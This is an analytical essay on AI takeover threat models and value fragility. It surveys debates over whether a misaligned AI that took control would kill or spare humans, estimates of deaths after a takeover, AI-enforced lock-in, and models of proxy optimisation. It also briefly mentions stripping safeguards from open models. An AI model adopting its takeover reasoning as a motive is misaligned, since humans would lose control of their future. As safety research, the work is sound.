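If value is fragile, an AI might also find a future run by humans nearly worthless, which could give it a strong motive to take over. Carlsmith doubts that fragility is central to the case for expecting takeover, because an AI that is certain to win needs only a slight preference for taking over. It might do so even if a human-run world gave it 99% of what it wanted. Even an AI with excellent values might take over, unless it objected to taking power as such.

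Fragility matters more when a takeover attempt might fail. If an AI values a human-run future 2% as much as one of its own, and a failed attempt is worth nothing to it, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 2%. But fragility alone does not make an AI value a human-run future so little. The AI might care mostly about tasks it can finish soon, long before humans reshape the universe to suit themselves. People could also make that future more attractive by credibly committing to share some power or resources with AI systems.

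### Whether slight concern would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that had taken over and was completely indifferent to humans would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and surrounding the Sun with collectors would freeze the Earth even if the AI never touched the biosphere. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars arrived and which survive mostly because some people like them.

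Paul Christiano replied that sparing humans would take too few resources for indifference to be the main issue. He guesses that an AI could gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year) on all kinds of things, including nature conservation and respect for gods that most people don't believe in. Because the difference in resources is so small, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide the outcome. Christiano thinks AI preferences will probably be messy enough to include one.

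Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect AI to leave the Earth alone. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that let the Earth keep its sunlight would give up that fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

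The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, which is the fraction of a sphere 150 million km in radius that a disc with the Earth's radius of 6,371 km would cover. This figure falls within Christiano's range, so he and Yudkowsky hardly differ about how little an AI would give up by sparing humans. Yudkowsky insists that such a small sacrifice gives an AI no reason to help if it doesn't care, but it does mean that very little care could be enough. His conclusion, which a reader quotes under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, applies only to superintelligences that "don't care about you".

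A small calculation shows how little care would do. Let w be the weight an AI gives to human survival, 1 − w the weight it gives to the share of resources it keeps for other purposes, and c the share that sparing people would cost. It spares them if

w > (1 − w)c,

which for a tiny cost is almost the same as w > c. With Yudkowsky's figure for c, a weight of one in a billion is enough. Survival is still all or nothing in this model, but the threshold lies right next to complete indifference and a very long way from full alignment.

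How well the survivors live could vary by degrees. Suppose the AI cares about their welfare, and that each doubling of their resources adds the same amount. If r is the share it gives them, it maximises

w ln r + (1 − w)(1 − r),

and the best choice is r = w/(1 − w), or very nearly w. An AI with a weight of one in a million would then give people a millionth of its resources. If it had only the Sun's output to share, that would be about 2,200 times the sunlight the Earth now receives. Twice the concern would buy roughly twice the share. If instead the AI valued every extra unit given to people equally, it would give them nothing at all until w passed one half, and everything after that.

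The calculation assumes the concern is for actual people. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an improved copy of that thing rather than keep the originals. He compares this with people who preserve a wilderness but redesign it to suit their tastes or to end the suffering of wild animals. This is value fragility on a smaller scale, since even a slight concern could be aimed at slightly the wrong thing. Such a concern could even make matters worse if an AI cared enough to keep people alive but misunderstood what they needed.

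A commenter on Soares's post describes a kind of concern that avoids some of this trouble. An AI trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, much as a decent person avoids treading on an animal without wanting more animals in the world. Such an AI would have no reason to build better humans, because it isn't trying to produce anything. But Soares thinks that getting an AI to still care even a tiny amount once it is fully capable and has reflected on its values is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. Christiano finds that confidence unjustified, since nobody knows how AI preferences form. So the wide gap between the survival threshold and full alignment is reassuring only if most alignment failures leave the AI with some concern for real people.

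### Trade and easily satisfied aims

Gains from trade might not protect people from an AI that cared nothing for them. Such an AI might still trade with people because of comparative advantage. A country that is better at making everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse at everything. But this argument compares trade only with no trade, and an AI with decisive power could also take what it wanted. Suppose a person does work worth one unit a day to the AI and lives on land and energy that the AI could use to produce three. The AI would gain from hiring the person only if it had to leave them the land and energy anyway. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI could take a person apart and use the atoms to build a better trading partner.

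Stranger kinds of trade do not require people to have anything useful to sell. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their own future could simulate AI systems that wrongly believed they had won, then reward the ones that had treated people kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Aliens might also trade with an AI for stored copies of human minds. Soares thinks this is plausible, but regards it as charity from aliens rather than an answer to why an indifferent AI would leave us alone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives such trades some weight in his own estimates, but warns that AI systems might not consider them until it is too late. Developers cannot test these trades or make them more likely in the way they can improve training, so they are a poor thing to count towards a safety margin.

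An AI could also want too little to make killing people worthwhile. Carlsmith points out that the paperclip example assumes an AI that values every additional unit of resources equally and cares about the entire future. A different AI might get 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources, or care only about the next few years. If it had several aims, however, the one that called for the most resources would eventually determine how it used whatever the others left over. An AI with modest aims might also take extra resources to protect what it already had, including from people who might build a rival. Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side in the discussion, replies to the last worry that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would take few resources even compared with keeping the humans alive, in which case people could survive, but under permanent guard.

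### Alive without control

Greenblatt first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case. That made extinction about 33% likely if a takeover occurred. He later revised his estimates to about a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would. The revised figures leave a 60% chance that at least half of humanity survives and a 20% chance that between half and 99% die. These are rough judgements, and Greenblatt says it would be insane to rely on them or to think they make takeover acceptable.

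Christiano gives a similar estimate, about a 50% chance that billions of people would die after a takeover. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days would barely affect their total resources, but it might decide which of them won. Each would therefore have a reason to seize resources from people or ignore damage to the climate. Weak AI systems might also kill many people because they could not yet control people by gentler means. If he is right, much of the danger comes before any system's power is secure, and an AI strong enough to win without a struggle would be less likely to kill people. Soares expects one system to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make such wars short.

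Survivors might keep the Earth and its sunlight, live on a converted asteroid, or exist only as stored copies that someone might later revive. Greenblatt's count of deaths excludes people who exist only as stored copies, as well as the case where everyone lives out a normal lifespan but human civilisation then ends. Two forecasters who expect the same outcome could therefore report different chances that AI kills everyone if they count these cases differently.

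In each of these cases humans have lost control completely, and nearly all of the long-run future belongs to the AI. Soares cares mostly about that future, so he says it doesn't much matter whether humanity ends up on a spare asteroid or dead. Shulman objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that warning them of near-certain death would be deceptive if survival with a small share of the future is a real possibility. Soares replies that people would care more about the wider future if they thought it over. Neither offers evidence for his claim about what people care about. Still, Shulman's point holds for anyone who mainly wants to live. For them, a comfortable life on a protected Earth is a middling outcome, and calling it a catastrophe on the scale of extinction would be misleading.

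People on that protected Earth would be comfortable only as long as the AI cared about them. If its values changed, or it built a successor that didn't share them, those people would have no way to defend themselves.

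## Whether the long-run future clusters at two values

The comfortable survivors on an Earth protected by an AI would have lost nearly all of the long-run future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks losses of this kind should be the main consideration when people act for the good of everyone, including those not yet born. His Maxipok principle is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

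Someone who follows Maxipok ignores differences between OK outcomes, which makes sense only if those differences are small. Bostrom offered the principle as a rule of thumb. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead objected that Bostrom had shown how much humanity's long-term potential matters, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to fulfil it.

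### What Dichotomy claims

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns Bostrom's condition into a precise claim, Dichotomy, about the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The claim is that, across possible futures, this difference clusters near zero and at some high value, with little in between, and that nothing people do can move an outcome outside the two clusters. The last part makes Dichotomy stronger than a two-peaked forecast, because someone can expect two peaks and still think that people could bring about something in the middle.

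To test what follows, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, with catastrophe itself worth zero. The baseline b is what happens if someone wastes the time or money they could have spent on action x. The action then adds

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

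The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making surviving futures better or worse.

Suppose new bioweapons create a 1% risk that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable forever. If a future in which civilisation survives without this government is worth 1, the government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05. Establishing it would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, yet anyone following Maxipok would do so. Given the 5% loss, the government would be worth establishing only if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

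Dichotomy supports Maxipok only with two further assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi call fairly innocuous. People must be able to change the probability of catastrophe meaningfully, and differences in value within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between clusters. In the world government example, a future that has lost 5% of its value might still belong to the upper cluster, but that loss outweighs a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk. If people can cut the risk by only one or two percentage points, Maxipok is a safe guide only when good futures differ in value by less than one or two percent.

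### Whether surviving societies would converge

Bostrom supported his view by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value might go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity. An object that comes close enough falls into orbit or hits the surface, and any other object escapes, so none stays suspended halfway.

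They doubt that every surviving society would be drawn in. A permanent dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could avoid moral arguments that might change his mind. Cultural evolution might push societies towards a single form, but people who understood the process could cooperate to resist it.

Wealth might produce convergence even among people who are mostly selfish. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

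ln x + 0.001y,

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds less than the one before, while each unit she spends on doing good always adds 0.001. She therefore stops at 1,000 units for herself. If she has 2,000 units she gives away half, and if she has a million she gives away 99.9%. A very rich civilisation in which nearly everyone had a weak wish to do good would devote almost all its resources to it.

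MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish desires can also be limitless. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. One person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once she is ahead, but if many people want this, they can compete forever. People who want to do good may also be mistaken about what is good, and use a galaxy's resources to build temples.

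One reader of the paper argued that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should move closer together in their moral beliefs if they pooled their evidence. But pooling evidence would not unite people with fixed commitments. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no amount of information will give them the same goal. Even if everyone agreed, futures would cluster at a single value that might not be high.

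### Whether value has a ceiling

Dichotomy could also be true because great futures are easy to reach. Suppose the value of an outcome is

V = tanh(W / c),

where W is total wellbeing, c is a constant and tanh is a function that rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1. A civilisation with W = 3c has a value of 0.995, and one ten times larger has a value of almost exactly 1. Any large and happy civilisation would then be near the top, so survival would be nearly all that mattered.

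This view has some intuitive support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in freedom and peace, with little suffering among animals or digital beings. They say they would not trade it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future was.

However, futures cluster at two values only if the ceiling is at the right height. If c is too large, surviving futures will be scattered along the slope. If c is too small, the present world is already near the top and the long-run future can add little value. The ceiling might also apply to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total by only a small fraction, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short range. A human future with twice the wellbeing would add about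 twice the value, so human futures would no longer cluster near the top.

A limit on how good the future can be does not imply a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that will either end their civilisation painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, a decision-maker should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper mistakenly gives the condition as a chance below 10%.) However bad a future is, a larger one of the same kind seems worse, so the values of bad futures could span an enormous range.

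This asymmetry could make survival undesirable. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia in a single solar system is close to the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best one is above it. Anyone who gave that worst future more than a one in 10²² chance would then have to conclude that survival is bad in expectation, the opposite of what Bostrom wanted to show. A reader replied that such futures are very unlikely, except when someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat, because beings with lives worse than death would end them if they could.

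### Whether the best uses of resources far exceed the rest

The last argument for Dichotomy assumes that some use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", produces far more value per unit than almost anything else. It doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled the universe with it would be so valuable that nearly every other future would be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi examine the claim that the best likely uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the other positive uses that future societies are likely to choose.

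The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless tells us little about what people will make. Almost none of them is a working car either, yet people build cars. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences are far above the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may behave similarly. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds, such as holding one's newborn child, are far better than others.

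MacAskill and Assadi also suggest comparing two offers. One guarantees ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The other gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years worth nothing. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than anything people feel now, the gamble would be the better offer. They think the guarantee is better, or not clearly worse. But human preferences may be a poor guide here, because evolution did not design people for happiness. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds but can't gain as much in that time, which may be why terrible pain is much easier to cause than rapture. Engineered minds might not have this imbalance, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

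### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, some groups might make it while others do something else. If the groups that make it own a share s of the universe, the future achieves roughly s of its potential value, and s could be anything from 0 to 1. People can also change s by small amounts, for example by giving better moral views more influence when nations divide up space. A ceiling on value would weaken this argument, since a modest share of resources might be enough to get close to the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the remaining groups might produce suffering, and the total value would then depend on how much suffering there was.

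A reader pointed out that dividing resources finely enough might create two clusters. Suppose each group has an independent 50% chance of using its share well. With four groups of equal size, the standard deviation of the total is 25 percentage points, so the future could easily be very good or very poor. With 10,000 groups it is half a point, and nearly every future in which humanity survives until the division will be worth about 50% of the maximum. The only other cluster would be futures in which humanity died out before then. But people could still move the upper cluster up by five points if they raised each group's chance of using its share well from 50% to 55%. Dichotomy rules out this kind of change.

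The argument from uncertainty is weaker, because averaging the two pictures may still leave little probability on middling values if the best futures are far better on the two-peaked one. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a graded picture, on which futures are spread between 0 and 10 units of value, and 10% to a two-peaked picture, on which a future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1,000. Every future in the graded picture is worth at most 1% of the maximum, so her average forecast has 95% of its probability near zero and 5% at the top. The two-peaked picture contributes 50 of the 54.5 units of expected value, so she would act almost as though she were sure of it.

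MacAskill and Assadi test whether the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true. They find no reason to think so for the ceiling on value. For convergence, someone might argue that objective moral truths would lead societies to converge, so a lack of convergence would mean that there are no such truths and that less is at stake. They reply that objective truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, since people could irrevocably commit their resources before hearing arguments that might change their minds. Valorium is harder to dismiss, because on some ways of comparing value between moral theories, the best futures are better if it exists.

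They object that this reasoning has no stopping point. Someone who takes seriously a small chance that the best uses are a thousand times better should also consider a hundred thousand times, then ten billion. If her credence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the expected value has no limit. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show that valorium is unlikely. MacAskill has also used similar reasoning. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that if people are merely uncertain whether a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, their expected distribution of value will still have a few uses far above the others. The case against Dichotomy therefore rests mostly on the possibility that resources will be divided, which can give the future an intermediate value even if valorium exists.

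### What could last

Maxipok might still be right if only extinction has effects that last. Dictatorships fall and values change, so efforts to improve governments or values may make no difference after a million years. But this would justify a narrower principle than Bostrom's. MacAskill and Assadi point out that AI systems that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation that humans had started. Someone who cared only about the survival of such a civilisation would have no reason to work on alignment.

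They think lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen. A government could have AI systems enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, these systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their current goals against the originals. Or groups could settle different star systems and keep them for ever, because interstellar distances make attack difficult and defenders could threaten to destroy what the attackers wanted. Brief events could then have permanent effects. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and by the end of that time have AI that could keep him in power for good.

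Nobody has seen an institution last on anything like that timescale, so the evidence for this is an account of how lock-in could work. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had earlier compared society to molten glass that people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review of the book, calls three of the claims behind the comparison contentious: that society is relatively easy to change now, that people can shape future values, and that history shows early flexibility followed by rigidity. A reader of the later paper doubted that even AI systems with fixed goals would behave the same way forever. New evidence would change their plans and might change what their concepts mean, including the concepts that define their goals. Backups protect a system's code from alteration, but they don't determine how it should apply an old rule to a situation nobody foresaw.

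### A weaker version of Dichotomy

Another reader, who had once broadly accepted Maxipok, thought that MacAskill and Assadi had chosen too strong a version of it. The reader argued that people can judge a rule of thumb only by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and that Bostrom never claimed his was always right. The reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most things that could be locked in and would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already cover them. The reader accepted exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

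This is a better defence of Maxipok than the original claim, because a few middling outcomes no longer refute it. But its lower cluster may be too broad. Futures at 1% and 9% of attainable value would both be catastrophes, yet moving from 1% to 9% adds as much value as cutting the risk of losing a near-perfect future by eight percentage points. People's lives could also differ greatly within the lower cluster. Sienicki and Sienicki treat existential catastrophe as a range of endpoints that includes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, because people can survive without a functioning civilisation, or live in one but have no say in it.

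MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. If he is right and that result becomes permanent, most of what people ordinarily call survival would be a catastrophe by the reader's 10% standard. Avoiding catastrophe would then require much the same work as improving surviving futures, and the disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi would be mainly about terminology. On Forethought's illustrative figures, making surviving futures as good as possible would add 36 times as much value as eliminating the remaining risk of catastrophe. MacAskill admits that improving surviving futures may also be much harder, which he considers the strongest argument against his position.

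Maxipok also has a practical advantage because, as another reader noted, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

### Why aligned AI might still produce a poor future

If people make a moral mistake, an aligned AI could carry it out. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such mistakes are easy to make even in a common-sense utopia. Digital beings might greatly outnumber humans. Treating them as property could then lead to mistreatment on a vast scale, but full voting rights would soon let them control society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives human values special importance. People might also fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge when those are essential to a good life, or insist on friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. The inhabitants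 of any of these futures could be entirely satisfied.

To show how one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future, they treat its value as a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N.

Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02, because one score is 0.03. If N factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is 2^(−N). The table gives the results for five factors.

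| Future | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% |
| Average | 3.1% |
| Better than 75% of futures | 3.4% |
| Better than 99.9% of futures | 48% |

The values of these futures are concentrated near zero rather than in two clusters, and higher values are steadily rarer. Fewer than one in a thousand futures reach half the maximum. The model is therefore evidence against the upper peak in Dichotomy. Under the model, avoiding a takeover does not ensure an outcome anywhere near the best one.

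The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also be wise about wellbeing and the use of space. If the five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would reach half the maximum. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that people can be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. An aligned AI could help people aim at a better future if they wanted one and used it to examine their values, but it would help much less if they only asked it to satisfy the values they already had.

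Readers may also reject the way Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value. On their measure, a future is less than half as good as the best one if getting it for certain would be worse than an even gamble between the best future and extinction. Anyone who says a common-sense utopia achieves only a small part of what is possible must therefore rank a gamble with a 40% chance of extinction above it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this ranking of outcomes, but they don't claim that anyone would be entitled to take such a gamble on behalf of other people. Someone who finds even the ranking absurd has good reason to think great futures are easier to reach than they claim.

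Moorhouse and MacAskill respond that views on which great futures are easy to reach have problems of their own. If value simply grows with the resources people use well, a wonderful civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. A ceiling on value avoids this, but the result then depends on how good and bad things combine. If each has its own limit, a single star system's worth of suffering could cancel more than half the value of a civilisation that filled the reachable universe. If the ceiling applies only after subtracting the bad from the good, a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness cancel out, and adding one small utopia makes the whole a great future. They consider separate limits more natural, but a great future would then have to be almost free of suffering, which makes it hard to reach. Subtracting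 first is the only approach they examine that makes great futures easy to reach, and they find its result strange.

### Catastrophe through power that people control

Alignment also leaves dangers other than a poor future. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it gives its users, whether or not it escapes human control. His concern is what Bostrom calls the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that there may be a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but a superintelligence that was very good at science might find one much sooner than people would alone, because the knowledge that leads to new medicines and materials can also lead to weapons.

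An aligned system might refuse to help a person use it this way, but Nielsen expects that other systems will be available that would not refuse, because armed forces will want fewer restrictions and people can remove safeguards from models that anyone can download. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain one such model to give much more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks that developers of a truth-seeking system have a fixed standard in reality, while people have to keep renegotiating what an aligned system should refuse to do.

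The chance that someone uses such a technology depends heavily on how many people have access to it. Suppose each person or group with access has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it that year is 0.1% if there are ten of them and 63% if there are 10,000. Making one company's AI more reliably aligned would not change these figures if everyone could get the same help elsewhere.

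Nielsen goes further, arguing that alignment research may have made catastrophe more likely. Training models on human ratings of their answers made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and its success drew enormous investment into the race towards superintelligence. He therefore prefers work that strengthens institutions and defences outside the AI companies. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also traces existential risk to human institutions, which would have to cope with value disagreements and coordination failures once intelligence and power were no longer scarce.

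Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material, watch for dangerous groups and use superintelligence for defence. People have dealt with many new technologies by responding to problems as they appeared. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected universal ruin, but laws and governments improved too. Nielsen fears that AI will advance too quickly for this to happen again, and he accepts that arguments on both sides still rest on toy models.

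Nielsen argues more convincingly that alignment is insufficient than that alignment research does harm. Whether it does harm depends on how much it speeds up dangerous discoveries compared with defences against them, which nobody has measured. Defenders would also need AI systems they could trust, so some of the institutions he wants to strengthen may depend on the research he criticises.

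## Mathematical models of small errors under strong optimisation

Arguments about slightly wrong values mostly rely on imagined minds and analogies. Mathematical models make the disagreement easier to examine because their builders must state exactly how a proxy differs from what people want. Most of these models develop Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. The department may produce more good research at first, but its staff eventually flood the journals with variations on the same paper.

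### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with a fixed number of features that people care about. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A designer gives an AI a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the AI keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the AI could slightly reduce an omitted feature and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy covers.

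Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety, and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. None of the four can fall below zero, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of variety and well-being, and the AI steadily increases the proxy by raising revenue and engagement together at the expense of the other two. The total rises from 16 to a maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. It is back at 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7, and it ends at 14.1 when variety and well-being reach zero.

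With two of the four features in the proxy, the final total is 14.1, so people keep 71% of the best possible value. The total is 10 with one feature, 17.3 with three, and 20 with all four, so this version of the model gives a graded outcome. If value were the product of the four features, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of flawed futures, omitting any one of them would reduce the total to zero.

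Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a catastrophic result in a different way, by letting the omitted features fall further. They prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off by any amount you name, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. This result requires a condition that Neth calls Compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad.

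Neth thinks this condition is too weak because the omitted feature may have a floor that prevents disaster. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and an AI that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that started with 3 units of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. He also thinks the condition is too strong because it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail on those views too.

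Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to satisfy. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every possible world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The assumption is plausible for most things people value, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because "worse than now" could mean a slight decline or a total loss. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results, this conclusion concerns only the long run and does not specify how soon the decline begins.

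Neth also objects that the model allows only proxies that ignore some features altogether. A designer might instead include every feature but give them the wrong weights, or measure something nobody cares about because it usually accompanies something people do care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result does not cover wrong weights, but Neth shows that it extends to the second kind of proxy, since its proof needs only a proxy that rises with whatever it measures.

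Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If an AI could leave unchanged every feature that its proxy omits, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain. People could reach the best possible world if they also kept replacing the proxy with one that covers the features they currently care about most and least. Neth replies that people would then have to measure every feature, including those they omitted because they couldn't measure them.

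### One badly misjudged outcome

An AI might take account of everything people value and still be wrong about particular outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers researchers who train an AI until its ratings of possible states of the world are close enough to human ratings, and then deploy it. The paper examines whether an AI with disastrous values could pass this test.

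They define an optimiser as any process with an adjustable power k that meets three requirements. At k = 0 it leaves the probability of each state unchanged. As k rises, the expected rating of the outcome, by the AI's own ratings, never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that the AI rates close to the best. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which gives each state x a probability proportional to

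p(x) × e^(k g(x)),

where p(x) is its initial probability and g(x) is the AI's rating. The AI's values are catastrophic if, as k grows without limit, the expected human rating falls to the lowest level any state has. This must happen for every optimiser and every set of initial probabilities, so the definition is a demanding one.

Suppose first that the world has a finite number of states, |X|, that ratings run from 0 to 1, and that humans give no state a rating of 1. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic AI can pass whenever the researchers tolerate an error rate of 1/|X| or more, which is an error about a single state. If the AI agrees with people about every other state but gives the worst state a rating of 1, a strong enough optimiser will bring that state about.

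They illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction where an AI controls two switches. People most want both trains to go straight on. If one train turns, there is a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Human rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

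If all four states are equally likely at first, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human rating | Expected human rating if the AI had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

At k = 0 the AI is no worse than one with perfect values, because neither has any influence. At k = 50 it almost always causes a crash, while the AI with perfect values almost always sends both trains straight on.

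The allowance for error shrinks quickly as the world gets more complicated. A junction with 20 switches has about a million states, so one mistake in a million could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But people may be easier to satisfy than this assumes. If they rate some states as perfect, and their ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic AI has to be wrong about all of the perfect states and at least one other. Otherwise, an optimiser might settle on a state that people love. If a tenth of the million states were perfect, the AI would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of all the states. Anyone who thinks great futures are easy to reach therefore has less reason to fear a few errors.

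Cross and colleagues find no such allowance when the world varies continuously, as it would if a state were the position of every atom in a box. Here the researchers guarantee that the AI's ratings are within some tolerance of human ratings on all but a given fraction of sampled states. A catastrophic set of values can meet this guarantee however small the tolerance and the fraction are. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike to the human ratings at the worst state, so that the AI rates that state highest. The spike can be so thin that sampling almost always misses it.

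The spike only needs to be small in total volume. In a world with ten dimensions, a region half as wide as the world in every dimension takes up less than 0.1% of the volume. Real situations have far more than ten dimensions, so an AI could be wrong about a fairly broad range of circumstances and still pass a strict test that samples evenly.

These proofs show that some values that would pass a test are catastrophic. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown that training would ever find such values, and they call the spike in their own proof unnatural. They expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to serve people well.

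### Misjudged trade-offs

Cross and colleagues also model an AI that gives features the wrong weights, a case Neth found missing from the earlier model. This AI cares about every feature that people care about and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them off differently. It will therefore end up at a state where it could increase one feature only by reducing another. Economists call the set of such states the Pareto frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that such an AI can drive human value down to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier is that bad.

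Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With some weights on these two goals, it would buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to people who hate them. A complete catastrophe, in which the AI brings about the worst possible state, requires a frontier with a shape that Cross and colleagues don't consider very natural.

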